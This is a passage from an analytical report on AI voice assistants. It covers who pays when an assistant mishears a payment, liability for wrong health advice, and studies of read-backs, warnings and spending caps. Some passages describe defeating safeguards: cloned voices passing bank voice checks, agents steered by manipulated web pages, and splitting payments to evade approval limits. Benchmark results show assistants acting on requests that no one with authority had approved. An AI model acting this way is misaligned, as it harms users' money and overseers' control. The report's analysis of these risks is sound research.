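A bank usually has to refund most of the money when a thief orders a payment in a customer's name. But if the customer's own assistant misunderstands an order, no rule in the US, the EU or the UK clearly settles who pays, and it may well be the customer. Someone hurt by an assistant's wrong advice about a medicine has even less protection. This matters for trust because a person who can count on a refund may reasonably use an assistant that makes more mistakes.

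### What the assistant heard, who spoke and who agreed

Recognition establishes what someone said, and identification establishes who said it. Authorisation means that a person entitled to spend the money agreed to this payment, including the payee and the amount. The table applies these distinctions to four cases.

| Case | Words heard correctly | Speaker identified correctly | Owner agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
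| A child orders a toy | Yes | Only if the assistant can tell the child from the parent | No, unless a parent allowed it |
| A television triggers a purchase | Yes | No, since nobody in the room spoke | No |
| A cloned voice passes a bank's check | Yes | No | No |
| The owner says "fifty thousand" and the assistant sends fifteen thousand | No | Yes | To a payment, but not to this amount |

Better speech recognition would prevent only the wrong amount. That mistake leaves the payee 35,000 short, and someone could lose a house as a result. The reverse mistake would send 35,000 too much. Better speaker identification would help with orders from a television or a cloned voice, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem of orders from a child. Some parents let a child spend ten dollars, so even an assistant that always identifies the speaker needs rules for what that person may order.

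### Accidental orders and overheard conversations

In January 2017, in the best-known accidental purchase, a six-year-old in Dallas talked to her family's Echo about a dollhouse and cookies, and both arrived. A television presenter in San Diego then repeated her order on air, and viewers complained that their own Echo speakers had tried to order dollhouses. Amazon replied that customers could return physical goods ordered through Alexa free of charge, and could set a code or turn off voice purchasing. These anecdotes don't show how often such orders happen. Free returns limit the buyer's loss from an unwanted purchase, but there is no equivalent remedy for a transfer to the wrong person.

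Newer assistants can hold a conversation, so they have to work out which remarks are meant for them. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in September on short scenes in which two or three people talk before one of them asks the assistant for something. It used 576 scenes in English and 576 in Mandarin, all with synthetic voices. In some tests, the researchers stopped the recording while people were still talking to each other, so the assistant should have stayed silent. In English, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replied anyway 21.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1, at its highest reasoning setting, did so 28.1% of the time.

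Gemini 3.5 Flash replied when it should have stayed quiet 48.2% of the time in English and 74.9% of the time in Mandarin. It had the second-best English score for handling complete scenes, so a model can evidently answer well without reliably staying quiet when it should.

A wake word would keep a smart speaker out of many of these conversations, so the rates have little bearing on an Echo that is waiting for "Alexa" and are more relevant to an assistant that keeps listening after the first request. Replying to a stray remark is also very different from buying something, especially if the assistant has to ask before it pays.

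Other scenes tested authority more directly. One person asked for something that was someone else's decision, and the decision-maker had approved it, refused it or not yet decided. GPT Realtime 2.1 handled 86.5% of the English scenes correctly, Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.0%. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the audio with a transcript that named every speaker, the two Gemini models still failed between 10% and 22% of the scenes about authority and about keeping secrets, so perfect voice identification would not have been enough. When the decision-maker had not given an answer, models that anyone can download carried out the request 28.6% of the time.

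### What a familiar voice still proves

A bank that identifies customers by voice first records a sample of each customer's speech. Software reduces the sample to a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. On each later call, the software makes a new list from the caller's speech, scores its similarity to the voiceprint, and accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

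A system that identifies customers by voice can accept the wrong person, called a false acceptance, or reject the real customer, called a false rejection. Requiring a closer voice match reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections, for instance of customers with a cold. Customers therefore need to know both rates, even if a bank advertises only one.

Voice cloning weakens the system in a way that measured error rates may not show, because testers can measure false acceptances with ordinary strangers instead of clones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a system accepts 97% of genuine customers and 1% of strangers, and that one caller in 1,000 is an impostor. Among callers who pass, only about one in 97,000 would be an impostor. But if impostors use clones that pass 80% of the time, that figure rises to about one in 1,200, so passing the check is almost no evidence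 that a caller is genuine. A stricter threshold won't help if the clone scores as high as the customer.

Voice clones also fool people. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who heard what sounded like an acquaintance asking for help with a relative's hospital bill. He sent 95,990 rupees in less than an hour, then reached the real acquaintance, who had never called.

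In *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, McConvey (2026) reported in October on the largest recent case, in which fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the bank Fideuram. The method is unclear, because his headline refers to messaging while CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026) describes a cloned voice on the phone. Neither is evidence that a clone passed an automatic voice check.

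CaraComp says that banks are responding with call-backs, confirmations in an app, delays, and a second approver for large transfers. The company sells face recognition, so it gains from doubts about voices, but the measures make sense because they no longer treat the voice as proof and instead require something a clone doesn't have, much as Apple Cash requires the owner's face or fingerprint. Other companies are trying to make phone calls themselves safer. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Pindrop and two other firms have added checks that continue throughout a call.

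Regulators have done less about voice identification. In the opinion article *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, Jakimenko (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act has a "gaping hole" where rules on verifying identity should be. India tightened its rules on labelling and tracing synthetic content this year, according to Seth. Labels are useful on videos, but a criminal using a cloned voice on the phone is unlikely to add one. British payment firms can hold a suspect payment for up to 72 hours, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting. This works even if nobody has spotted the cloned voice.

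### How US law divides the loss

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, Regulation E, cover debit cards, bank transfers and payment apps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer initiates without actual authority and that does not benefit the customer. According to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, the customer loses at most $50 if she reports such a transfer within two days of discovering it and at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days, with no cap after that.

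The rules protect even careless customers. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer. Writing a PIN on the card does not increase the customer's liability, and no contract can take these rights away. The bank therefore bears most of the loss when a thief uses a cloned voice to get into an account.

The bank must also correct errors, which include "incorrect" transfers. It normally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money in the meantime, and longer in some cases (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*). If a customer says "fifty thousand" and the bank's own voice agent sends fifteen thousand, the customer has a good argument that the bank made the error.

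A customer who makes the mistake herself is in a much weaker position. If she names the wrong Anna, the bank has made the transfer she asked for, so she depends on the recipient's honesty to get the money back. Someone who sends money to a fraudster, as the man in Kolkata did, is generally in the same position. But if the fraudster tricks a customer into revealing her password and makes the transfer himself, it counts as unauthorised, and she could lose much less.

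An outside assistant's misunderstanding falls between these categories because of an exception written for people. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives someone, such as a relative or co-worker, a card or PIN and authority to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority. The customer can end her liability for future transfers by telling the bank that the person no longer has permission.

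There are at least three ways to apply this to an assistant that sends the wrong amount:

| If the law regards the assistant as | Then the transfer is | And the loss falls on |
|---|---|---|
| A person to whom the customer gave access | Authorised, even if the assistant exceeded its instructions | The customer |
| A tool, like a keyboard | The customer's own | The customer |
| Something that had no authority to send that amount | Unauthorised | Mostly the bank |

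Lawyers disagree about who will bear the loss. Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), regards the dispute between customer and bank as largely settled, since whoever hands over credentials, to a human or an AI, is generally responsible for the result. Lande, in *New Reg E Liability* (2026), thinks AI agents could dramatically increase what banks have to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the law uncertain but warns that customers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Goodwin's reading follows the wording about relatives most closely, but it would oddly give a customer who gave a clear order less protection than one who left her PIN on her card.

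The company behind the assistant may have duties too. According to the CFPB, a firm that issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers counts as a financial institution, and must therefore investigate errors. A company whose assistant has its own wallet might meet that test, but one whose assistant only passes a saved card's identifier to a shop, as Alexa+ does in the purchase described earlier, probably would not.

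A different law covers credit cards and caps the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. It treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had "apparent" authority, which arguably includes an assistant that exceeded its instructions. But according to a copy of the Goodwin article on Mondaq, cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The parent with the unwanted dollhouse would therefore be better off if they had paid by credit card rather than debit card.

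American regulators and lawmakers have not settled the matter this year. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies not to use their agents to avoid blame. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports that members of the House of Representatives asked witnesses on 2 December who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority. The payments company FIS pointed them to the existing rules, which lawyers interpret in opposite ways.

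### The rules in the EU and the UK

European law uses similar categories. Under the EU's current payment directive and Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, with exceptions such as fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The bank must also put right a payment it carried out wrongly. But if the customer supplied the wrong account number, the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to get the money back.

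The EU is about to replace its payment rules. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). The governments adopted their formal position on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, 2026, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*). Ecovis expects the regulation to apply about 21 months after publication (*RegRally Insights*, 2026), so customers will wait until about 2028 for the new rules.

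The new regulation is tougher on banks in fraud cases. Linklaters explains that the provider bears the loss if a fraudster initiates or alters a payment. Banks will also have 15 business days to refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank, subject to conditions. That rule would not cover a caller who posed as a friend, as the one in Kolkata did, but Ecovis says that providers will owe refunds for other scams if their own fraud prevention was inadequate.

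Banks will have to compare the payee's name with the account number on every transfer. This check catches a payment to "Anna" that would go to a stranger's account, but not a payment where the assistant picks Hannah from the contact list instead of Anna, because Hannah's name and account number match.

The text makes it harder for an agent to pay without the customer's involvement. Shops can take some payments, such as subscriptions, without a new identity check. Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request doesn't qualify for that exemption. A fingerprint or a code would show that the right person was present, although she could still approve the wrong amount.

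In the UK, victims who are tricked into sending money can recover up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The scheme covers fraud, not errors such as an assistant mishearing "fifty", but Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might use it as a model for agents' mistakes.

British authorities have mostly asked questions so far. In March, the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether payments by AI agents need new regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). The same month, the competition authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by AI agents (The Payments Association, *Agentic commerce in UK retail*). In July, the Treasury asked how the rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments should change, in a consultation that closed on 6 October (Simmons & Simmons, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation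 HM Treasury Consultation*, 2026).

Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) explains why the old categories fit badly. An agent might pay a genuine invoice twice, or choose a fraudulent shop because of manipulated web pages, while staying within the permissions its user gave it. The law firm argues that users could hardly trust agents if they bore every such loss, but that making providers bear them all might make useful services too expensive to offer.

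That describes the dilemma fairly when the user's instructions were vague, as in "book me a cheap hotel". It is less convincing when the assistant mishears an amount, because the customer gave an exact order and only the provider can improve the speech recognition. The provider also holds the evidence. Ashfords says firms will need to keep a record of the instruction, the permissions in force and the steps the agent took, since otherwise a customer who said "fifty" has no way to prove it.

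The table sums up the position for payments from a bank account.

| What happened | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| A thief orders a payment | Mostly the bank's loss, if the customer reports it in time | Mostly the bank's loss |
| The bank's own system sends the wrong amount | The bank must correct it | The bank must correct it |
| The customer names the wrong payee | Usually the customer's loss | Usually the customer's loss, though the bank must try to recover it |
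| A fraudster persuades the customer to pay | Usually the customer's loss | UK: refund up to £85,000. EU: refund in some cases under the new rules |
| An outside assistant misunderstands the customer | Unsettled, possibly the customer's loss | Unsettled |

### Who answers for wrong health advice

Health advice has no equivalent of Regulation E, so an injured person usually has to sue. The terms of service make it harder to win. OpenAI, for example, tells users in its terms not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. Such a clause doesn't automatically defeat a claim, but it lets the company argue that the user should have checked the answer.

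Whether software is regulated as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Software meant to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a device and must meet safety requirements. A general assistant that answers a question about ibuprofen may not count as one, even if the listener relies on it just as much. These rules mainly control what companies may sell and don't by themselves compensate anyone who is harmed.

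Product liability law might apply when a voice assistant gives a wrong answer. In the US, it can hold a manufacturer responsible for a dangerously defective product without proof of negligence, as the Consumer Bankers Association explains. But a court would first have to accept that a wrong answer is a defect in a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

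The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software but not mere information. If an assistant gives a wrong dose, a court will have to decide whether the software malfunctioned or only supplied wrong information, like the newspaper in the Krone case that printed incorrect advice about a horseradish treatment.

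Since January 2026, California has barred AI developers from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The rule might stop an assistant from calling itself "Doctor Li", the title that won older people's trust in the Chinese experiment, but it doesn't improve the answers.

### Trusting the refund

A refund reduces the user's own loss in the delegation formula. The table shows how far this lowers the success rate needed for the unchecked $200 transfer, where success is worth 50 cents. The $5 stands for the trouble of making a claim.

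| Cover for an error | User's average loss per error | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | 99.75% |
| Everything above $50 | $50 | 99.0% |
| Full refund, after $5 of trouble | $5 | 90.9% |
| The same, but one claim in five fails | $45 | 98.9% |

The owner in the earlier example has an assistant that gets 97% of transfers right, and without cover she loses an average of about $5.50 per transfer. With a certain refund, she gains an average of about 34 cents, so she can reasonably delegate even if she knows exactly how often the assistant fails. She trusts the bank to refund her, so delegating doesn't mean she overtrusts the assistant. The bank pays out an average of $6 per transfer, which gives it a strong reason to demand a better assistant or refuse orders from this one.

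If one refund claim in five fails, as in the last row, most of the benefit of cover disappears and the 97% assistant is no longer worth using. Because the law is unclear, someone could judge the assistant's accuracy perfectly and still lose money by overestimating her legal protection. She also has to notice the error in time to report it, which the simulated electricity customers often failed to do.

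This may help explain why surveys find more trust in AI payments when a bank or card network is involved. Respondents may expect the same mistakes but a better chance of getting their money back. The Consumer Bankers Association credits limits on liability with giving Americans the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. That explanation is plausible, but the association can't show that the limits were the cause, since cards were also convenient. The large card networks now go beyond the law and charge customers nothing for unauthorised transactions. But neither the law nor the networks' promise covers a payment an assistant makes by mistake if that payment counts as authorised.

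Some companies may fill the gap themselves. American Express launched a scheme called Agent Purchase Protection in April, according to the website State of AI. The Consumer Bankers Association wants the industry to write common rules for everyone involved, including AI developers and shops. It also warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through newer systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. A customer could then lose the right to a refund for the sake of a small saving.

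Compensation protects people much less in health than in payments. A bank can return $200 and leave the customer almost where she started, but compensation for a wrong dose comes after the injury, if it comes at all. Someone deciding whether to act on a spoken answer about medicine should therefore assume that she will bear nearly all of the harm herself.

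## What confirmations, warnings and limits achieve

A wrong payment may not be refunded and a wrong dose can't be undone, so it is better to stop errors before they do harm. In one large test, making voice agents spell and repeat details raised the share of details they recorded correctly from about 54% to 79%. But the simulated callers in that test corrected every mistake they heard, while real people miss about half of them. Spoken warnings make more people say they would ask a doctor. Spending caps limit how much an error can cost but don't reduce how often errors happen.

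### Read-back with a caller who always listens

A read-back prevents a wrong payment only if the user notices the mistake and the assistant corrects it. In *Tau-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (September 2026) tested how well voice agents carry out the assistant's part. In each of 200 tasks, an agent phoned a simulated customer to fill a gap in a record, such as a name, a phone number or a medicine. The customer spelled accurately when asked and corrected any wrong read-back. The agent could submit only one answer, which had to match exactly to count.

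In one version, the instructions suggested checking letter by letter when unsure but left the decision to the agent. In the other, a script told the agent to ask, spell or read back, correct, confirm and only then submit. Ray and Barres tested both versions with four systems: Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and GPT-Realtime-2 at two reasoning settings. Each system attempted every task in ordinary sound, in heavy noise, and with interruptions and restarts, for a total of 4,800 calls.

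Pass@1 in the table covers only calls with ordinary sound. Pass^3 is the share of tasks an agent completed in all three sound conditions, which is harder than succeeding three times in one condition.

| Measure | Agent decides when to check | Scripted spelling and read-back |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, easy details | 64.0% | 87.3% |
| Pass@1, hard details | 44.3% | 71.3% |
| Pass^3, lowest to highest system | 14–41% | 37–54% |

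The script raised Pass@1 by 15 to 37 percentage points, depending on the system, and added 21 to 28 seconds to a call. Even so, no system got much more than half of the details right in all three conditions. A text agent completed all 200 tasks, so difficulty understanding the task does not explain the errors.

The agents were weakest at correcting errors. When they decided for themselves what to check, they corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked, and often kept the wrong value or made up a new one. The earlier estimate of the value of read-back was based on the assumption that a caught error does the user no further harm. That is too optimistic if the assistant still pays Hannah after the user says "no, Anna".

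Some details are also much harder than others. Without the script, the agents got 60% of dates right in all three conditions, compared with 47% of phone numbers, 30% of people's names and less than 2% of medicines. The medicines came from a standard list that the agents couldn't see. An assistant with access to such a list might do much better, just as it's easier to pick out one of twelve saved payees than to transcribe a stranger's surname.

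Software can also check a detail without relying on the user's attention. In a small additional test, Ray and Barres had the agents collect several details per call. When the system validated each detail and let the agent retry the wrong ones, the share of calls with every detail correct rose from 64% to 82%.

### Why people say yes to the wrong thing

People are worse at catching errors than the simulated customers were. In Hong and Findlater's laboratory study, *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (2018), participants missed more than half of the speech recognition errors when they heard the recognised text read aloud. In follow-up studies, pauses between words helped participants catch errors, but repeating the text did not.

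In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) tried slowing the read-back voice only where the recogniser's confidence was low. They asked 48 people to read sentences aloud, listen once to Google's transcription of each, and say whether it was right. Participants judged 85% of the sentences correctly with selective slowing, 80% at normal speed and 76% when the voice was always slow. Only the difference between 85% and 76% was statistically significant. Selective slowing took people only 7% longer than normal speed, so if it does help them detect errors, it adds little delay.

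Those percentages overstate how well listeners detected errors, because they include sentences with no errors. When participants had to point out what was wrong, they found 49% of the errors and only 2% of the words that the recogniser had added. Yet 94% of them agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal speed. People may therefore put too much trust in checking by ear, as well as in the assistant.

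Users may catch more errors in a payment read-back than the participants did, because it is shorter than most of these sentences and users know whom they want to pay. But they may also catch fewer, because the participants only had to find errors, while someone at home may be cooking at the same time. If users catch half of the errors instead of the 90% assumed earlier, the success rate needed for the $200 transfer with read-back rises from 98% to 99.6%, nearly as high as with no check.

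Habit makes confirmations less effective. If an assistant gets 98% of payments right, listening carefully changes the user's answer only once in 50 times. The best figures on this come from on-screen prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

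Anthropic used these results to promote an automatic check that replaces such prompts, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Still, the decline during a session is a good reason for voice assistants not to ask users to confirm every song and timer. The company also reports that users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans its agent proposes. People may think harder about larger decisions, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

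A screen can make people better at deciding which actions to approve if it shows the right information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent. In one scenario, the user had said that an auditor should receive only summary totals, and the agent proposed sending the auditor a file. The recipient was correct, but the agent had built the file from the full invoices.

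Volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw a short description of the action. When the screen showed the exact details, the user's original instruction and the agent's earlier steps, they approved between 24% and 33%, depending on the layout. Approval of legitimate requests fell only from 92% to between 86% and 88%, so the extra information mostly helped volunteers tell the two kinds of request apart. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds to between 33 and 39 seconds.

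An assistant could hardly read all that aloud before each payment. A prompt like "Send 200 dollars to Anna?" is closer to the short description, which worked worst. Many products with a screen don't use it to show more detail, either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives examples of prompts that ask users to allow an action without any context.

### When the assistant hears correctly and answers wrongly

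When a voice assistant correctly repeats a health question, its wrong answer can be more convincing. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) describes a test of this from March and April 2020. In it, 32 adults, with an average age of 42, read four scripted questions about medicines aloud to four simulated assistants, each with its own name and voice. A researcher controlled the replies.

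All the advice came from the 2018 experiment with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, in which clinicians had judged it dangerous for the person described. For instance, someone with a headache who takes a blood thinner heard a list of painkillers that included aspirin.

Before giving the advice, the assistant repeated the question either correctly or in a garbled form based on Siri's mistakes, such as "you have a bad smell". After the advice, it either stopped or added that the information "is not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". Each participant heard all four combinations in random order, then said what they would do.

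Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 trials. They did so in 33 of the 64 trials with a correct paraphrase and still did in 21 of the 64, about a third, with a garbled one. The evidence that a garbled paraphrase made them less likely to follow the advice is weak, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time on the usual two-sided test. They wanted to look for further information in 26 trials with a garbled paraphrase, compared with 17 with a correct one.

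When the assistant garbled its paraphrase of a question, participants had good reason to doubt the answer. But some took a correct paraphrase as evidence that the answer was right, though it showed only that the assistant had heard the question. "The trust comes right there," one said. Bickmore and colleagues still recommend paraphrasing because it exposes misunderstandings, but they warn that it can create misplaced trust when the answer is wrong.

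Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar effect in a screen-based task. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI's advice more if they could see that its assessment of the photos agreed with its assessment of the specifications, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed.

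### Warnings and referrals

The disclaimer had a clearer effect than the paraphrase. Participants said they would contact a doctor or other health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with a disclaimer, but in only 4 of the 64 without one. Bickmore and colleagues don't report how many participants followed the advice with and without the disclaimer, so in some of those 19 trials, participants might have looked up the medicine instead of taking it even without the disclaimer.

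In interviews, some participants said the disclaimer made the assistant seem more professional, because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Others thought it only protected the company from lawsuits, or said it made the answer longer and more confusing. Participants also said that if they heard it every time, they would stop taking it seriously and give up on the assistant. The experiment measured first impressions, so it can't show how quickly a warning loses its effect with repetition.

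Newer tests use text. Denecke and Gabarron's results on disclaimers were inconclusive. In a stronger test, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 US adults to different warnings. A control group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a series of cards, each explaining a particular risk with an example.

The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. But the cards did not make participants more confident in deciding when to use AI. Average confidence was 3.97 out of 5 in the control group and 3.85 among those who read the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

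Zhou and colleagues found that the cards lowered trust, but didn't test whether they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, so the study doesn't show whether trust became better calibrated. The cards reduced people's preference for AI over web search on medical questions but made no measurable difference for lifestyle advice or emotional companionship, which is some evidence that people discriminated between tasks. Among people who knew little about AI, trust fell further without a corresponding change in confidence, so the cards may discourage some of them from using AI without helping them learn when an answer is safe to use.

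Chatbots now rarely warn users that they aren't doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a study of typed mental health questions, 11% of 35,055 answers from 41 models included a disclaimer. One model included one in 91% of its answers, while 21 models did so in less than 2%.

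Referrals are far more common. In the same study, 95% of the answers to patients and caregivers recommended seeing a professional. That is sensible advice, but because nearly every answer includes it, it doesn't help a listener decide whether to go tonight or next month. An instruction to call an emergency number is more useful if the assistant recognises the emergency, which ChatGPT Health often failed to do in its written test.

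Refusing to answer prevents both bad and good advice, as Alexa's record in the 2018 experiment showed. Caution can also change what care people seek. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment with a chatbot at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, raises the concern that models trained to warn against medicines may lead patients to ask their doctors for tests instead. An unnecessary scan is usually less dangerous than a wrong dose, but it costs money and can lead to further treatment.

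### Caps, approved payees and delays

Payment limits work even when the user isn't listening, but they also block larger payments that the user wants to make. An assistant with a $50 limit can't send a friend $200.

A cap also has to apply to total spending. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes simulated attacks in which splitting a payment into small pieces always worked when there was no limit on the sum and never worked when there was one. Amazon requires outside shops to ask for a code when a single purchase exceeds $100, so that rule alone wouldn't require a code for three mistaken purchases of $90. The customer would still have to approve each one, but that may offer little protection if they say yes out of habit.

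Besides limiting the loss, Amazon's ban on new payees in financial add-ons rules out payments to strangers and leaves the assistant with fewer names to confuse. The assistant can still pick the wrong person if Anna and Hannah are both on the payee list. The list also has to be right, so someone must set it up carefully, preferably on a screen.

Delaying a payment gives users time to cancel it, but this helps only those who notice the mistake in time. If users have 24 hours to cancel and spot half of the errors in the written receipt within that time, the average loss per error falls by half. Users who never read receipts gain nothing, and recipients, such as a babysitter, have to wait a day for their money. Holding only suspect payments, as British firms are allowed to do, causes less inconvenience but depends on how well the firm recognises them.

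Approval on a second device or an unlocked phone, as with Apple Cash, confirms who is paying and lets the screen show the payee and the amount. Showing these details helps only if the owner still reads them.

Companies could save the strictest checks for payments that are hard to recover. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing users whether they can undo an action and asking for extra confirmation if they can't. For payments, that would mean stricter checks on a $200 transfer to a new payee than on a $200 purchase with free returns. There is little direct evidence of how many wrong payments any of these limits prevent.

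### Arguing with users who trust too much

Warnings and limits usually treat all users alike. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an assistant that adapts to each person's trust in it. In the on-screen experiments, participants answered each of 30 questions, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

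When trust was below 5, the assistant added an argument for its answer on the next question, and when trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong. In the experiment with a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, each version of the assistant had 30 users. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8% on questions where the user and the model initially disagreed and trust was very low or very high.

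Both kinds of mistake became less common. Users with low trust rejected 44% of the model's correct answers instead of 65%, and those with high trust accepted 42% of its wrong answers instead of 56%. In related experiments with simulated AI advice, always showing the same arguments generally helped less. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance, but telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

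A home assistant couldn't easily copy this, because it would have to know how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this trust from people's earlier decisions and the AI's record, but their estimates matched the reported ratings only moderately and were poor at identifying very low or very high trust. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which can itself correct overtrust, as the previous experiments on feedback showed. People rarely get such feedback when they ask about medicines.

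High trust may also be deserved. If an assistant is right 99.9% of the time, showing users an argument against each of its answers would mostly lead them to reject correct ones. For payments, it would be simpler to adapt the assistant's questions to its own uncertainty than to the user's trust. For instance, it could ask "Anna Berg or Anna Bauer?" only when both names match the request.

Current agents only partly match their checks to the risk of error. In Ray and Barres's calls, they checked hard details more often than easy ones, but none checked more often with the caller voice it understood worst. For three of the agents, the success rate was 15 to 28 percentage points lower with the worst voice than with the best. A customer whose accent the agent understands poorly would therefore face more errors without getting more checks.

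### Better judgement or cheaper errors

Some safeguards help users judge the assistant, while others only reduce the number or cost of its errors.

| Safeguard | Effect on errors | Effect on the user's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and read-back | Fewer | Reveals mishearing, but may make a wrong answer more convincing |
| General warning | None directly | Lower, but not clearly more accurate |
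| Spending cap | Cheaper | None |
| Approved payees | Fewer | None |
| Delay with a receipt | Cheaper, if the user notices | More accurate, if the user reads the receipt |
| Detailed approval on a screen | Fewer | Helps the user judge a particular action |
| Arguments matched to trust | Fewer wrong decisions | More accurate reliance, in experiments with feedback |

For payments, limiting how much an error can cost may be enough. Someone who can lose at most $20 doesn't need to know precisely how often the assistant gets things right. No cap can limit the harm from a wrong drug dose in the same way, so the user's judgement matters more there, but the evidence that warnings improve that judgement is weak.

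Every check also takes time. Twenty-five extra seconds on one payment a week add up to about 22 minutes a year. That time is well spent if it prevents a $200 mistake, but the delay can remove most of the convenience that made voice attractive. None of these experiments followed users long enough to count how many stopped using voice.

These safeguards burden some users more than others. A person who can hardly type gains so much from paying by voice that 25 seconds hardly matter, but a step that requires a screen or a fingerprint can make the payment impossible without help. Blind people can't check the text by sight, and practice with synthetic speech doesn't seem to make up for that. In a laboratory study of 12 blind and 12 sighted people, reported in *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues, 2020), the blind participants caught only 40% of recognition errors by ear,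 about as few as the sighted participants.

Safeguards that work without their attention or eyesight suit these users best. A relative or a bank employee can help set up a list of payees and a weekly cap once, and both apply to every payment after that. Slower speech when the recogniser is unsure also needs no screen, although Nowrin and Vertanen tested it only on sighted people.
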